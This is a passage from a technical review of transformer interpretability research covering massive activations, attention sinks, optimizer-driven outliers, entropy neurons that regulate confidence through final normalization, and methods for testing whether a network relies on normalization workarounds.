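Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, give a different account, concerning massive activations. (They are not the Sun and colleagues who studied the weakness of deep layers.) They tracked the largest coordinates through Llama and Qwen models, counting attention and feed-forward layers separately. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 such layers, massive activations appear at layer 4 and disappear at layer 62. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72, they appear at layer 14, and layers 70 and 72 remove them. All five are feed-forward layers.

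Between those points, the other layers add only about a hundredth to a thousandth as much to the affected coordinates, so the extreme values stay in the residual stream until a late layer cancels them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that massive activations emerge abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction.

It may seem odd that a layer can produce such values from a normalized input. The feed-forward layers in these models compute

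$$F(y) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,y)\odot(W_{\text{up}}\,y)\big),$$

where SiLU is another name for swish and leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. Sun and colleagues found that, for the affected tokens, it has almost no effect. The layer then multiplies one linear function of $y$ by another, so each output coordinate is a quadratic function of $y$. For the coordinates that spike, a single term dominates:

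$$F(y)_k \approx a_k\,(s\cdot y)^2 = a_k\,d\cos^2\theta.$$

Here $s$ is a unit vector, $a_k$ is a large constant, and $\theta$ is the angle between $s$ and $y$. The last step holds because $y$ has length $\sqrt d$ when the gain is treated as part of the weights. If $y$ points in a random direction, $\cos^2\theta$ averages $1/d$, so the output averages $a_k$. If $y$ points exactly along $s$, the output is $d$ times that average, or 4,096 times in Llama 2 7B. All the spiking coordinates have nearly the same $s$, which explains why they spike together and in nearly fixed proportions.

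The first token reaches this direction because it can attend only to itself. Early attention layers therefore apply a fixed linear map to whatever token comes first, and this map turns it towards $s$. Sun and colleagues tried every token in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary at the start of a text, and 99.65% developed massive activations. Most of the exceptions across the models were rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed during training. Full stops and line breaks attend mainly to themselves in the early layers, so they undergo a similar transformation when they appear later in the text.

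### From extreme values to a constant vector

Normalization turns tokens with massive activations into nearly the same vector. Suppose two of a vector's 4,096 coordinates are 2,000 and 1,000, and the rest have a typical size of 1. Its root mean square is about 35. After RMSNorm without gain, the two large coordinates are about 57 and 29, and the others are around 0.03. A second token with the same two large coordinates but unrelated values in the others would have a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the first.

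The next layer thus receives a fixed vector that carries almost no information about the token. Sun and colleagues describe this vector as an implicit parameter because, like a learned weight, it stays nearly the same for every input. The vector gives the token a nearly constant key. An attention head can learn queries that match this key, which makes the token an attention sink.

Massive activations are so large that, unlike a reference component of moderate size, they leave almost none of the other signals in the next layer's normalized input. Their exact size hardly matters, since doubling activations of 2,000 and 1,000 would barely change the normalized vector.

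To test whether models need massive activations, Sun and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens each. They counted an attention head as having an attention sink if one token received more than 30% of the head's attention on average.

| Version | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
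| Normalization on both sides of each layer | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Same, but input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gated attention, one gate per coordinate | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |

Normalizing both the input and the output of each layer, as Gemma 2 and 3 do, limits how much a layer can add to the residual stream at once. This suppressed the massive activations and slightly improved the predictions. Attention sinks remained about as common, so they don't require massive activations. With DynamicTanh, the first token still became a sink, even though a large coordinate could no longer shrink the others. Gated attention nearly eliminated both the sinks and the massive activations.

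The gates had to depend on the stream's current content. With fixed learned gates, 42.2% of the heads still had a sink, and the largest activation was 1,922. This suggests that sinks let a head change its output based on context, which a fixed gate can't do.

SwiGLU was not necessary for massive activations either. They also appeared in models with simpler feed-forward layers and in one with only attention layers, where they grew to 637 over many layers. But SwiGLU makes it easy to create them in a single step.

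These results show that a model can learn to work without massive activations if its design makes them difficult or unnecessary, but not that someone could safely remove them from a trained model, whose later layers depend on them.

### Do the two papers disagree?

Most of the apparent conflict arises because the two groups focus on different outliers. Sun and colleagues explain massive activations, which are extreme values in a few tokens, while Qiu and colleagues concentrate on residual sinks, which are coordinates that are large in most tokens. Their results on massive activations agree, since both found that gated attention greatly reduces the largest activation without making predictions worse. The two kinds of outlier do overlap in some models. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, coordinate 1423 is both a residual sink and one of the two coordinates with massive activations.

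The 7-billion-parameter experiments provide little evidence about residual sinks, because they recorded only the largest activation. A model with a peak of 92 could still have a residual sink, since Qwen3-Next has one with a peak of 38.5. The perplexities were also rounded to one decimal, and at a perplexity of 10, a difference of 0.1 corresponds to about 0.01 in loss. Clipping residual sinks raised the loss by 0.003 in the experiments by Qiu and colleagues, which is too small to detect at that precision.

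Two sets of experiments with DynamicTanh gave conflicting results. It raised the loss by 0.252 in one, or about 29% more perplexity, and did no harm in the other. Learning rates may explain much of the difference. Qiu and colleagues compared a DynamicTanh model trained at 0.0005 with a baseline trained at 0.0043, whereas Sun and colleagues used 0.0003 for both. Normalization may therefore do more to help a model tolerate high learning rates than to improve what it can eventually learn. The experiments also differed in model size and data, so this is only a plausible explanation.

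The successful DynamicTanh model counts against the strongest version of the rescaling hypothesis, which is that training depends on outliers rescaling other coordinates through normalization. The model matched the baseline without normalization across coordinates or added gates. However, it kept the softmax in attention, where sinks can weaken a head's output by drawing weight away from other tokens. Sinks were more common in this model than in the baseline, so it may have relied more on them to control the output of its heads.

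### Do massive activations regulate gradients?

Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, propose that massive activations matter mainly during training. An attention head passes information forward from the tokens it attends to, and training passes gradients back along the same route. If $a_{ts}$ is the attention that token $t$ gives to token $s$, and $g_t$ is the gradient at the head's output for token $t$, the gradient at the value vector of $s$ is

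$$\sum_{t\ge s} a_{ts}\,g_t.$$

Suppose 2,000 later tokens each give half their attention to the first token. If their gradients all have the same size and direction, the first token receives 1,000 times the gradient of any one of them. Real gradients partly cancel, and Chen and colleagues found that in models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens.

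When the input vector $x$ is large, RMSNorm shrinks the gradient passing back through it, the same effect that can weaken late layers in deep models. RMSNorm multiplies the gradient's norm by at most $\max_i|g_i|/\mathrm{RMS}(x)$, where the $g_i$ are the gains. The size of $x$ strongly affects how much gradient reaches earlier layers, even though it barely changes what later layers receive.

If massive activations grow in response to these gradients, weakening the gradients should make the activations smaller. Chen and colleagues tested this by multiplying each value vector $v$ by $\|v\|^2/(\|v\|^2+C)$. This shrinks small vectors, such as those of sink tokens, along with their gradients. In a model with 300 million parameters, the ratio for the first token's gradient fell from 40.3 to 5.6. Massive activations shrank substantially, but attention sinks remained.

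Because this change also affects the model's predictions, they added a control that altered only the gradients and left the forward computation unchanged. Massive activations again shrank, and most attention sinks remained. The control could compute everything the ordinary model could, so this is good causal evidence that gradients influence the growth of massive activations.

The formula shows that large activations weaken gradients, but not that training enlarges activations for this reason. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, and a smaller gradient at the first token does not in itself reduce the loss. The formula also sets no upper limit on the size of activations, as McClendon and colleagues point out.

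They found that the size of the largest activation depends strongly on weight decay. Across training runs, its peak was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the decay setting, so quadrupling the decay roughly halved the peak. Without decay, the activation kept growing throughout training. Sun and colleagues saw the same effect in their 7-billion-parameter model, where turning off weight decay raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275 and perplexity from 10.1 to 10.4. Since the activation tripled without improving predictions, its size probably wasn't tuned to a precise purpose.

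Another of their experiments fits the gradient explanation less well. When they computed the training loss only on tokens 1,024 to 4,096 of each text, the share of heads with a sink fell from 46% to 13%, but the largest activation rose tenfold to 38,470. Under the gradient explanation, weaker sinks should concentrate less gradient and so produce smaller activations. However, they measured sinks over only 64 tokens, and this model had never trained to predict tokens that early in a text, so its sinks may have been stronger in longer texts.

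*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that gated attention in Pythia-410M reduced the concentration of attention, the gradients at the value vectors and the massive activations together. This fits the gradient explanation. It fits the account by Sun and colleagues equally well, because a model with gates no longer needs a constant vector to attract attention. Both could be true, since Sun and colleagues explain what massive activations do in a trained model, while the gradient explanation covers how training makes them so large. Residual sinks need a different explanation, because they occur in most tokens, including those that receive little attention and therefore little extra gradient.

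### How much does the optimizer explain?

Residual sinks could also come from the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. Nearly all language models are trained with Adam or its variant AdamW, which scales each weight's update according to that weight's own recent gradients. Because this treats each coordinate separately, a few can grow large even if nothing about language sets them apart.

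Kaul and colleagues tested this on models with 130 million parameters. They measured outliers by kurtosis, which is about 3 for normally distributed activations and much higher when a few are extreme. They developed OrthoAdam, which applies a fixed random rotation to the gradients, computes Adam's update, and rotates the result back. Some models used a modified softmax whose weights can add up to less than 1, so that attention heads don't need an attention sink.

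| Optimizer | Softmax | Gains in RMSNorm | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Modified | One per coordinate | 230.4 | 26.6 |
| Adam | Modified | One shared gain | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| Gradient descent with momentum, trained 8 times longer | Modified | One shared gain | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| OrthoAdam | Modified | One shared gain | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | Ordinary | One shared gain | 323.0 | 27.3 |
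| OrthoAdam | Modified | One per coordinate | 380.9 | 26.7 |

With the modified softmax and a shared gain, replacing only the Adam optimizer lowered kurtosis from 140 to 3 and barely affected perplexity, so Adam contributes to the outliers. *S2D* (2026) cites this and similar evidence to argue that the outliers' extreme sizes are preventable artifacts.

But the last two rows show that the optimizer isn't the whole cause. Outliers returned under OrthoAdam when the model had either an ordinary softmax or a separate gain for each coordinate. The effect of separate gains fits the rescaling bound, which requires the outlier to have a much smaller gain than the rest. A simpler explanation is that separate gains treat coordinates differently, whatever the optimizer does. A shared gain also doesn't rule out rescaling, since small weights in the next matrix can reduce the effect of a large coordinate.

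Training experiments suggest that which coordinates become large depends on chance. McClendon and colleagues compared three runs of Pythia-410m with different random seeds and found no overlap in their three largest coordinates at the sink token. They also found that the raw gradients were far too weak to maintain these coordinates against weight decay, and that AdamW's rescaling of the updates made up the difference. So the optimizer helps determine where outliers appear and how large they get, but the architecture affects whether they appear at all. Qiu and colleagues also used Adam, and adding GatedNorm still lowered the largest activation from 2,800 to 430.

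A model with low kurtosis may still use a large component to control normalization. With one shared gain, RMSNorm treats all directions alike, so a large component spread over many coordinates changes the scale factor just as much as one of the same length concentrated in a single coordinate. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, OrthoAdam and the modified softmax together reduced the typical largest activation after the first token from 7,051 to 132. Spread evenly over 2,000 coordinates, a component of length 7,051 would be only about 158 in each. OrthoAdam may therefore have removed the outliers, or it may have rotated part of them into a direction where they don't show up in this measurement. Averaging the residual stream over many tokens would help tell which, because a component that most tokens share would remain in the average whatever its direction.

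## Do language models use normalization to set their confidence?

Entropy neurons are the best-tested example of a language model using normalization to control its output. They change a prediction's confidence mainly by changing the scale factor of the final normalization, which researchers have confirmed by intervening on trained models. These neurons explain only part of a model's confidence, and their effect seems to weaken and even reverse in the largest GPT-2 model.

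### Lowering confidence without changing the ranking

A language model's loss on a token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so confident mistakes produce large losses. Suppose tokens A, B and C have logits of 4, 2 and 0, which give them probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The loss is 0.14 if A comes next and 4.14 if C does. Halving the logits lowers A's probability to 0.67 and raises C's to 0.09, which changes the losses to 0.41 and 2.41. If only A or C can come next, halving the logits reduces the average loss when C comes next more than about 13% of the time.

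Researchers usually measure confidence by entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, which is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely (1.10 for three tokens). Halving the logits in the example raises the entropy from 0.44 to 0.83.

The final normalization fixes the length of the vector that the unembedding receives, so a model can't halve its logits by halving its final vector. To reduce them, it has to use part of that fixed length for a component that the unembedding ignores.

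Let $x$ be the vector that enters a final RMSNorm, and let $A$ be the unembedding combined with the gain. Let $n$ be a vector perpendicular to $x$ that has no effect on the logits, so $An = 0$. The directions with this property form the null space of $A$. Adding $n$ to $x$ gives the logits

$$\sqrt d\,\frac{A(x+n)}{\|x+n\|} = \sqrt d\,\frac{Ax}{\sqrt{\|x\|^2+\|n\|^2}}.$$

The numerator is the same as before, but the denominator is larger. If $n$ is $t$ times as long as $x$, every logit shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1+t^2}$. Halving the logits requires $1+t^2 = 4$, so the unread component $n$ must be $\sqrt3 \approx 1.73$ times as long as $x$.

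For example, let $x$ = (1, 0, 0, 0), let RMSNorm have a gain of 1, and let the unembedding rows be (2, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). No row uses the fourth coordinate. RMSNorm turns $x$ into (2, 0, 0, 0), and the logits are 4, 2 and 0. Setting the fourth coordinate to 1.73 doubles the vector's length, so RMSNorm produces (1, 0, 0, 1.73) and the logits halve to 2, 1 and 0.

| Length of the unread component, relative to $x$ | Logits | Probabilities |
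|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 3.58, 1.79, 0 | 0.84, 0.14, 0.02 |
| 1 | 2.83, 1.41, 0 | 0.77, 0.19, 0.05 |
| 1.73 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| 3 | 1.26, 0.63, 0 | 0.55, 0.29, 0.16 |

A single neuron can do this for any prediction because it can always write the same unread vector. It could not instead subtract half of the prediction, because the prediction differs from one token to the next.

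If the stream contains nothing else in that direction, adding an unread component a tenth as long as $x$ lowers the logits by only 0.5%. The effect is much larger if the stream already contains an unread component in that direction. Starting from (1, 0, 0, 1.73), which has length 2, adding 0.2 to the fourth coordinate lowers the logits by 8%, and subtracting 0.2 raises them by 9%. A neuron that writes in this direction can therefore lower or raise confidence, depending on whether it adds to the existing component or cancels part of it.

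With layer normalization, the calculation is the same after subtracting the mean.

### The part that does not shrink

If the final normalization has a bias $b$, the bias adds a constant $Ub$ to the logits, where $U$ is the unembedding, and the scale factor does not divide this constant. Suppose tokens A, B and C have logits 4, 2 and 0, made up of a scaled part (4, 1, 0) and a bias part (0, 1, 0). Halving the scaled part changes the logits to 2, 1.5 and 0, and shrinking it to less than a third of its original size puts B above A. An unread component is therefore guaranteed to preserve the ranking only if there is no bias, as in the usual form of RMSNorm.

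*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) uses this split to study how models combine evidence. It writes the log-odds between two tokens, which is the difference between their logits, as

$$\frac{N(h)}{\sigma(h)} + b\cdot w,$$

where $h$ is the final residual stream, $\sigma(h)$ is the scale factor, $w$ is the difference between the two tokens' unembedding rows, and $N(h)$ is what the layers have written in favour of one token over the other. The paper compares inputs that contain one piece of evidence with inputs that contain two pieces that agree. The ratio between the average scaled log-odds in the two cases is the product of a factor for the change in $N$ and a factor for the change in scale. If the layers write 1.6 times as much evidence but the scale contributes a factor of 0.8, for instance, the scaled log-odds rise by a factor of only 1.28.

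Shrinking the logits without a bias is equivalent to raising the temperature for one prediction. This raises that prediction's entropy unless the logits are already equal. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) shows that raising the temperature at each token can nevertheless lower the entropy of a whole text. In its two-token example, the first token is a near coin flip. One outcome makes the second token almost certain, while the other leads to another near coin flip. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the entropy of the pair from about 1.08 to 1.05, because the model then chooses the predictable branch more often.

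A model could also control its confidence directly. In *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, the output layer computes the cosine between the final vector and each token's embedding, then multiplies it by the separately stored norm. For example, cosines of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 give logits of 4, 2 and 0 with a norm of 10, and 2, 1 and 0 with a norm of 5.

### A neuron that seemed to do nothing

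*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) reported the first clear evidence of this mechanism, found in a search for neurons with large weights. Such neurons are probably useful, since their weights stay large despite weight decay. In a version of GPT-2 Medium, neuron 945 of the last layer had the 15th-largest weights of all, yet it changed the logits more evenly across the vocabulary than any other neuron did. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so the neuron seemed to have almost no effect on the prediction.

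To find out what the neuron did, they fixed its activation at various values and compared the results with those for 20 ordinary neurons from the last two layers. Higher values sharply increased the final scale factor and the entropy, but hardly changed the rank of the correct token. The loss rose or fell depending on whether the model had been underconfident or overconfident.

They also found a neuron in the previous layer that wrote in nearly the opposite direction (the cosine between the two neurons' output vectors was −0.886). Raising this neuron's activation lowered the scale factor and the entropy. This follows from the arithmetic if the stream already contains an unread component that one neuron lengthens and the other shortens.

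Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues caution that forcing a neuron to a chosen value doesn't show that the model uses it this way on ordinary text. Raising the first neuron's activation sometimes lowered the entropy, possibly because the unread component sometimes points opposite to the neuron's output, so that the neuron cancels part of it.

### Directions the unembedding barely reads

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, looked for the same pattern of weights in other models and tested how the neurons work. For a neuron with output vector $w$, they took the cosine between $w$ and the unembedding row $u_j$ of every token $j$, and calculated the variance:

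$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w) = \mathrm{Var}_j\!\left(\frac{u_j\cdot w}{\|u_j\|\,\|w\|}\right).$$

Entropy neurons combine a low variance with a large $\|w\|$.

Stolfo and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small's unembedding barely responds to about a dozen directions in the residual stream. The unembedding turns 768 coordinates into 50,257 logits, so it has more than enough outputs to respond to every direction. They used a singular value decomposition, which divides the residual stream into perpendicular directions and gives each a number for how strongly it affects the logits. These numbers drop sharply to nearly zero around the 755th of the 768 directions. The remaining directions are an effective null space, because their influence is tiny but not exactly zero.

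The researchers then measured the share of each neuron's output length that lies in this null space. With 12 unread directions, a random vector's share would typically be about $\sqrt{12/768}$, or 12.5%. Entropy neurons write almost exclusively into this space.

Entropy neurons may use a null space that developed for reasons other than setting confidence. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in whether training used dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero. The version with dropout had weaker responses overall, and the difference was largest for about the ten weakest directions. They suggest that dropout encourages a model to store information redundantly, which leaves some directions unused. In earlier work, Nicola Cancedda linked the weakest directions to attention sinks.

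### Ablations with the scale factor free and frozen

To test whether the neurons really act through normalization, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss in two ways. In one version, the final normalization recomputed its scale factor for the altered vector. In the other, they froze the scale factor at its original value, so the neuron could affect the logits only directly. If $T$ is the average absolute change in loss with the scale factor free and $D$ the change with it frozen, then

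$$1-\frac{D}{T}$$

estimates the share of the neuron's effect that passes through the scale factor. If $T$ were 0.010 and $D$ were 0.002, for example, the share would be 80%.

An experiment on GPT-2 Small compared six entropy neurons with 100 randomly chosen neurons from the same layer, using 25,600 tokens of web text. Freezing the scale factor made no significant difference for the random neurons, but it greatly reduced the effect for the entropy neurons, in some cases to a small fraction of its original size.

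The neurons also occurred in GPT-2 Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. The share of their effect that depended on the scale factor was about 80% in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma, where neurons with the same pattern of weights work mostly by changing the logits directly. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that differences in architecture and training cause this variation.

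These percentages describe how individual neurons work, not how much of a model's overall confidence those neurons determine. But the experiment used activations from ordinary text, which addresses the main doubt about the earlier experiment.

### What makes the neurons active?

One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, number 2378 in the last layer, seems to hedge against mistakes. When Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at its average, the loss fell slightly on tokens that the model predicted correctly but rose on tokens where it was confidently wrong. In one text, the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes". The neuron was active there and limited the loss.

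A model can predict repeated text confidently because it can copy what came next the first time. Attention heads that do this, such as the second head in the "Harry Potter" circuit, are called induction heads. Stolfo and colleagues repeated passages of 100 tokens and capped neuron 2378's activation during the second copy at its average from the first. Entropy fell by up to 70%, though it was already low because the repetition had made the model much more confident. In ordinary web text that repeated a six-token phrase, the drop was at most 20%.

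Induction heads help activate the neuron. When the researchers forced the most important head to attend only to the first token, the neuron's average activation on repeated text fell from about 9 to 4. It stayed near 8 when they replaced the head's output with its average over repeated text. The neuron therefore seems to respond mainly to a general signal that text is repeating, not to the particular token the head copies. Supplying the same average output the first time the text appeared had little effect, so the signal must also depend on other parts of the model.

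*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) extends this idea to prompts that contradict what a model learned in training. It proposes that entropy neurons affect whether the model copies its answer from the prompt, and tests this by ablating them and counting how often the source of the answer changes. Rescaling alone can't change which token has the highest logit, so if an ablation changes the model's top choice, the neurons must also act in another way, such as through a small direct effect on the logits or by shifting the balance between the scaled logits and the bias.

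### The same neurons without normalization

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work with constant scale factors. In these models, an unread component can't change the confidence, because it no longer affects the number the model divides by. As a control, they also fine-tuned models that kept normalization.

The same three neurons in GPT-2 Medium ranked highest as entropy neurons in the original, the control and the model without normalization. Replacing each neuron's activation with its average lowered the original model's entropy by over 3% but changed its loss by only 0.1%. The effect was weaker in the control, and neither entropy nor loss changed measurably in the model without normalization.

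The neurons kept their distinctive weights even though they no longer had any effect. So researchers can use a pattern of weights to find candidate neurons, but not to show that a neuron is regulating confidence.

Larger models seem to rely on these neurons less. In a forum post also titled *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, the researchers report that ablating the top three neurons had about a tenth as much effect in GPT-2 XL as in GPT-2 Small, and that the direction was reversed. The neurons lower confidence in GPT-2 Small but raise it in GPT-2 XL. (The paper's appendix describes the ablation in GPT-2 XL as increasing confidence, and calls this a reversal. But ablation also increased confidence in GPT-2 Medium, so the forum post's description is more consistent.)

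The researchers suggest that the effect is weaker because GPT-2 XL's null space is less distinct. When directions are ranked by how strongly the unembedding responds to them, the response declines gradually, without the sharp drop seen in GPT-2 Small. They don't explain the reversal. It could occur if the neurons in GPT-2 XL mostly cancel an unread component written by other parts of the model, but nobody appears to have tested this.

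### How much of a model's confidence do they explain?

If entropy neurons were a model's main way of limiting its confidence, disabling them should make it overconfident. Some models without normalization did become overconfident. The table shows their average entropy and their calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

| Model | Measure | Original | Fine-tuned with normalization | Without normalization |
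|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | Entropy | 2.86 | not given | 2.53 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Calibration error | 0.019 | not given | 0.034 |
| GPT-2 XL | Entropy | 2.396 | 2.358 | 2.381 |
| GPT-2 XL | Calibration error | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.025 |

(The paper gives GPT-2 Medium's original calibration error as 0.0019, but its confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020 shows that this is a misprint.)

In GPT-2 Medium, entropy fell by about 12% without normalization, compared with just over 3% when Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three neurons in the original model. Those neurons could therefore account for roughly a quarter of the 12% drop. This estimate is rough because the model may have other entropy neurons, and replacing an activation with its average leaves any constant effect in place. Fine-tuning may also have caused some of the drop.

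In GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning alone lowered the entropy more than fine-tuning and removing normalization together, so the model without normalization was slightly less confident than the fine-tuned control. This fits the report that GPT-2 XL's entropy neurons raise confidence, although removing normalization also changed many other things.

The comparison is closer in GPT-2 Small, where ablating the top three neurons in the fine-tuned control brought its entropy to about 2.785, the same as in the model without normalization. But the losses still differed by about 0.06, or 2%. The two models were equally confident on average, but they evidently differed in accuracy or in which tokens they were confident about. Baroni and colleagues conclude that disabled entropy neurons don't fully explain the overconfidence. They suggest that the other layers also work less well because their inputs are more variable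 without normalization. The slides for *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, a 2026 conference version of the work by Baroni, Khara and colleagues, still list the cause as an open question.

### Other influences on confidence

Most neurons can change confidence directly by raising some logits relative to others. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found that many neurons near the end of GPT-2 Medium lower the logits of a related group of tokens, such as years. These neurons are active more often when the next token does belong to the group. The researchers propose that the model combines them with neurons that raise the same logits, which gives a more reliable estimate than any one neuron could.

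Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which move predictions towards or away from each token's overall frequency in text. When a model is unsure, its predictions tend to resemble these frequencies. One such neuron in Pythia 410M lowers confidence by making common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely. Because the model otherwise overestimates common tokens, this brings its predictions closer to the true frequencies. Unlike pure rescaling, these neurons change the proportions between the logits.

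Training after the initial stage also changes confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after they were trained to act as assistants. It selected the ten neurons with the lowest LogitVar from the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weights. These neurons were largely the same before and after, with very similar weights, and the paper concludes that they can't explain the difference in confidence. That goes further than the evidence, because the neurons could be more or less active after training even if their weights stay the same. In the GPT-2 models without normalization, neurons kept their characteristic weights but lost their effect entirely.

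Reinforcement learning can make models overconfident too. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) studied training that rewards answers a program verifies as correct. As the entropy of the models' predictions collapsed, their confidence became less reliable. Adding a reward for higher entropy reduced the problem, and penalizing entropy made it worse. The overconfidence could come from larger differences in what the layers write for each token, from a smaller unread component, or from both. Splitting the log-odds as in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* would help distinguish these causes.

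## How can a researcher show that a network relies on a workaround?

A network relies on a workaround if some component of a vector keeps a value readable after normalization and a later layer uses that value. To show this, researchers can probe for the value, look for the component, change the component with and without letting the scale factor change, and then retrain the network in a form that shouldn't need the workaround. Several standard methods for studying language models hold the scale factor fixed, so they can miss a workaround.

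### Probing before and after normalization

A researcher can train one probe to read the value from the vector before normalization and another to read it afterwards. If only the first probe succeeds, normalization has probably removed the value or made it hard for the next layer to use. If both succeed, the vector's direction contains information about the value.

In the earlier example $(v, -v, 40, -40)$, a probe can distinguish $v = 3$ from $v = 6$ after normalization, because the first coordinate is 0.106 when $v = 3$ and 0.210 when $v = 6$. If the researcher sets the 40 and -40 to zero in the recorded vectors and normalizes them again, the first coordinate is 1.414 in both cases, and the probe can no longer distinguish them. This check shows whether a suspected component makes the value readable, and it doesn't require running the network again.

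A probe may recover information that the network doesn't use. Because a normalized vector almost always identifies the prompt, a powerful enough probe could compute nearly any value from it. A linear probe is a fairer test, since the next layer also begins by multiplying the vector by a matrix. But if the first token always has a very long vector, even a linear probe can seem to read length when it only detects first tokens. Testing the probe on tokens of the same kind guards against this mistake, but only an intervention can show that the network uses the value.

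### Finding a large component that later layers hardly read

The component should be large enough to affect the scale factor but have little direct effect on the next layer. A small gain is one sign of a weak direct effect, but large weights in the next matrix can cancel it out. A gain of 0.1 followed by a weight of 10 has the same effect as a gain of 1 followed by a weight of 1.

Folding combines the two. If $y$ is the normalized vector before gain and bias, and the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, then

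$$W(g\odot y+b) = \big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\big)\,y + Wb.$$

The researcher multiplies each column of $W$ by the matching gain and adds $Wb$ to the layer's own bias, which leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The length of each column in the resulting matrix measures how strongly the layer responds to that coordinate.

The constant $Wb$ can mislead researchers who forget it. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* gives an example from GPT-2 Small. In the prompt, John and Mary go to a store and John gives the bag to someone, so the model should predict "Mary". The folded bias raises "John" by about one logit relative to "Mary", which is a third of the total difference of about three logits. This bias is unrelated to how the model works out who received the bag. Averaging over pairs of prompts with the names swapped cancels it.

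A large component with little direct effect is only a candidate workaround, because its size may come from the optimizer or an attention sink, as with the outliers in language models. Searching coordinates one at a time can also miss a real workaround that is spread over many of them.

### Changing the component with the scale factor free and frozen

To find out what the component does, the researcher changes its size and runs the network twice, once with the scale factor recomputed and once with it frozen, as in the experiments on entropy neurons. The difference between the two runs is the effect of the change through normalization.

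The table shows what happens to the first coordinate of $(v, -v, 40, -40)$ when the researcher deletes the 40s.

| Vector | Scale factor | First output for $v = 3$ | First output for $v = 6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Original | 0.106 | 0.210 |
| Without the 40s | Recomputed | 1.414 | 1.414 |
| Without the 40s | Frozen | 0.106 | 0.210 |

For $v = 3$, the scale factor is 28.4 with the 40s and 2.12 without them. When the 40s are removed, recomputing the scale factor raises the first output from 0.106 to 1.414, while freezing it leaves the output at 0.106. The whole change of 1.308 therefore comes from normalization. If a later layer also used the 40s directly, it would lose that input in both runs, so the difference between the runs would not include that loss.

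*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which asks when open models can help explain closed ones, gives this split as a formula. Let $h$ be the vector before an intervention, $h'$ the vector after it, and $f$ the scale factor. The original output minus the altered one is

$$\frac{h}{f(h)}-\frac{h'}{f(h')} = \frac{h-h'}{f(h)} + h'\,\frac{f(h')-f(h)}{f(h)\,f(h')}.$$

The first term is the effect with the scale factor frozen, and the second is the effect of changing the scale factor. For the first coordinate in the example, they are 0 and −1.308.

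Either column for $v$ alone shows that the 40s control the size of the output. Comparing the two columns shows that the 40s also preserve information, because without them the outputs for 3 and 6 are the same. The entropy-neuron experiments established an effect of the first kind, on output size. To show that a component preserves a value, the researcher also has to vary the value and check that the network stops responding to it when the component is removed.

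The result can depend on how the researcher removes the component. Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, mean ablation with its average, and resample ablation with its output on some other text. Researchers often prefer the last two because they keep activations closer to their usual values. But if the reference is always 40, its average and its value on any other text are also 40, so both methods leave it unchanged and show no effect.

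Zero ablation removes a constant reference, but it may push activations outside their normal range. Later layers have never received a first coordinate of 1.414 for these inputs, and a network can fail on an unfamiliar vector regardless of what the removed component did. Freezing the scale factor creates a different problem, because it turns the vector without the 40s into (0.106, −0.106, 0, 0), which has length 0.15, whereas normalization always gives a vector of four coordinates length 2.

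Small changes reduce both problems. Raising the 40s to 44 lowers the first output by 9% when the scale factor is recomputed, but doesn't change it when the scale factor is frozen. If the network's behaviour shifts in proportion to such changes, that is more convincing evidence than a collapse after deletion.

### Self-repair through the scale factor

Removing almost any component changes the scale factor somewhat, even one unrelated to a workaround. Researchers noticed this effect while studying self-repair, in which a model's performance drops less than expected when they remove one of its parts. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer, another often compensated.

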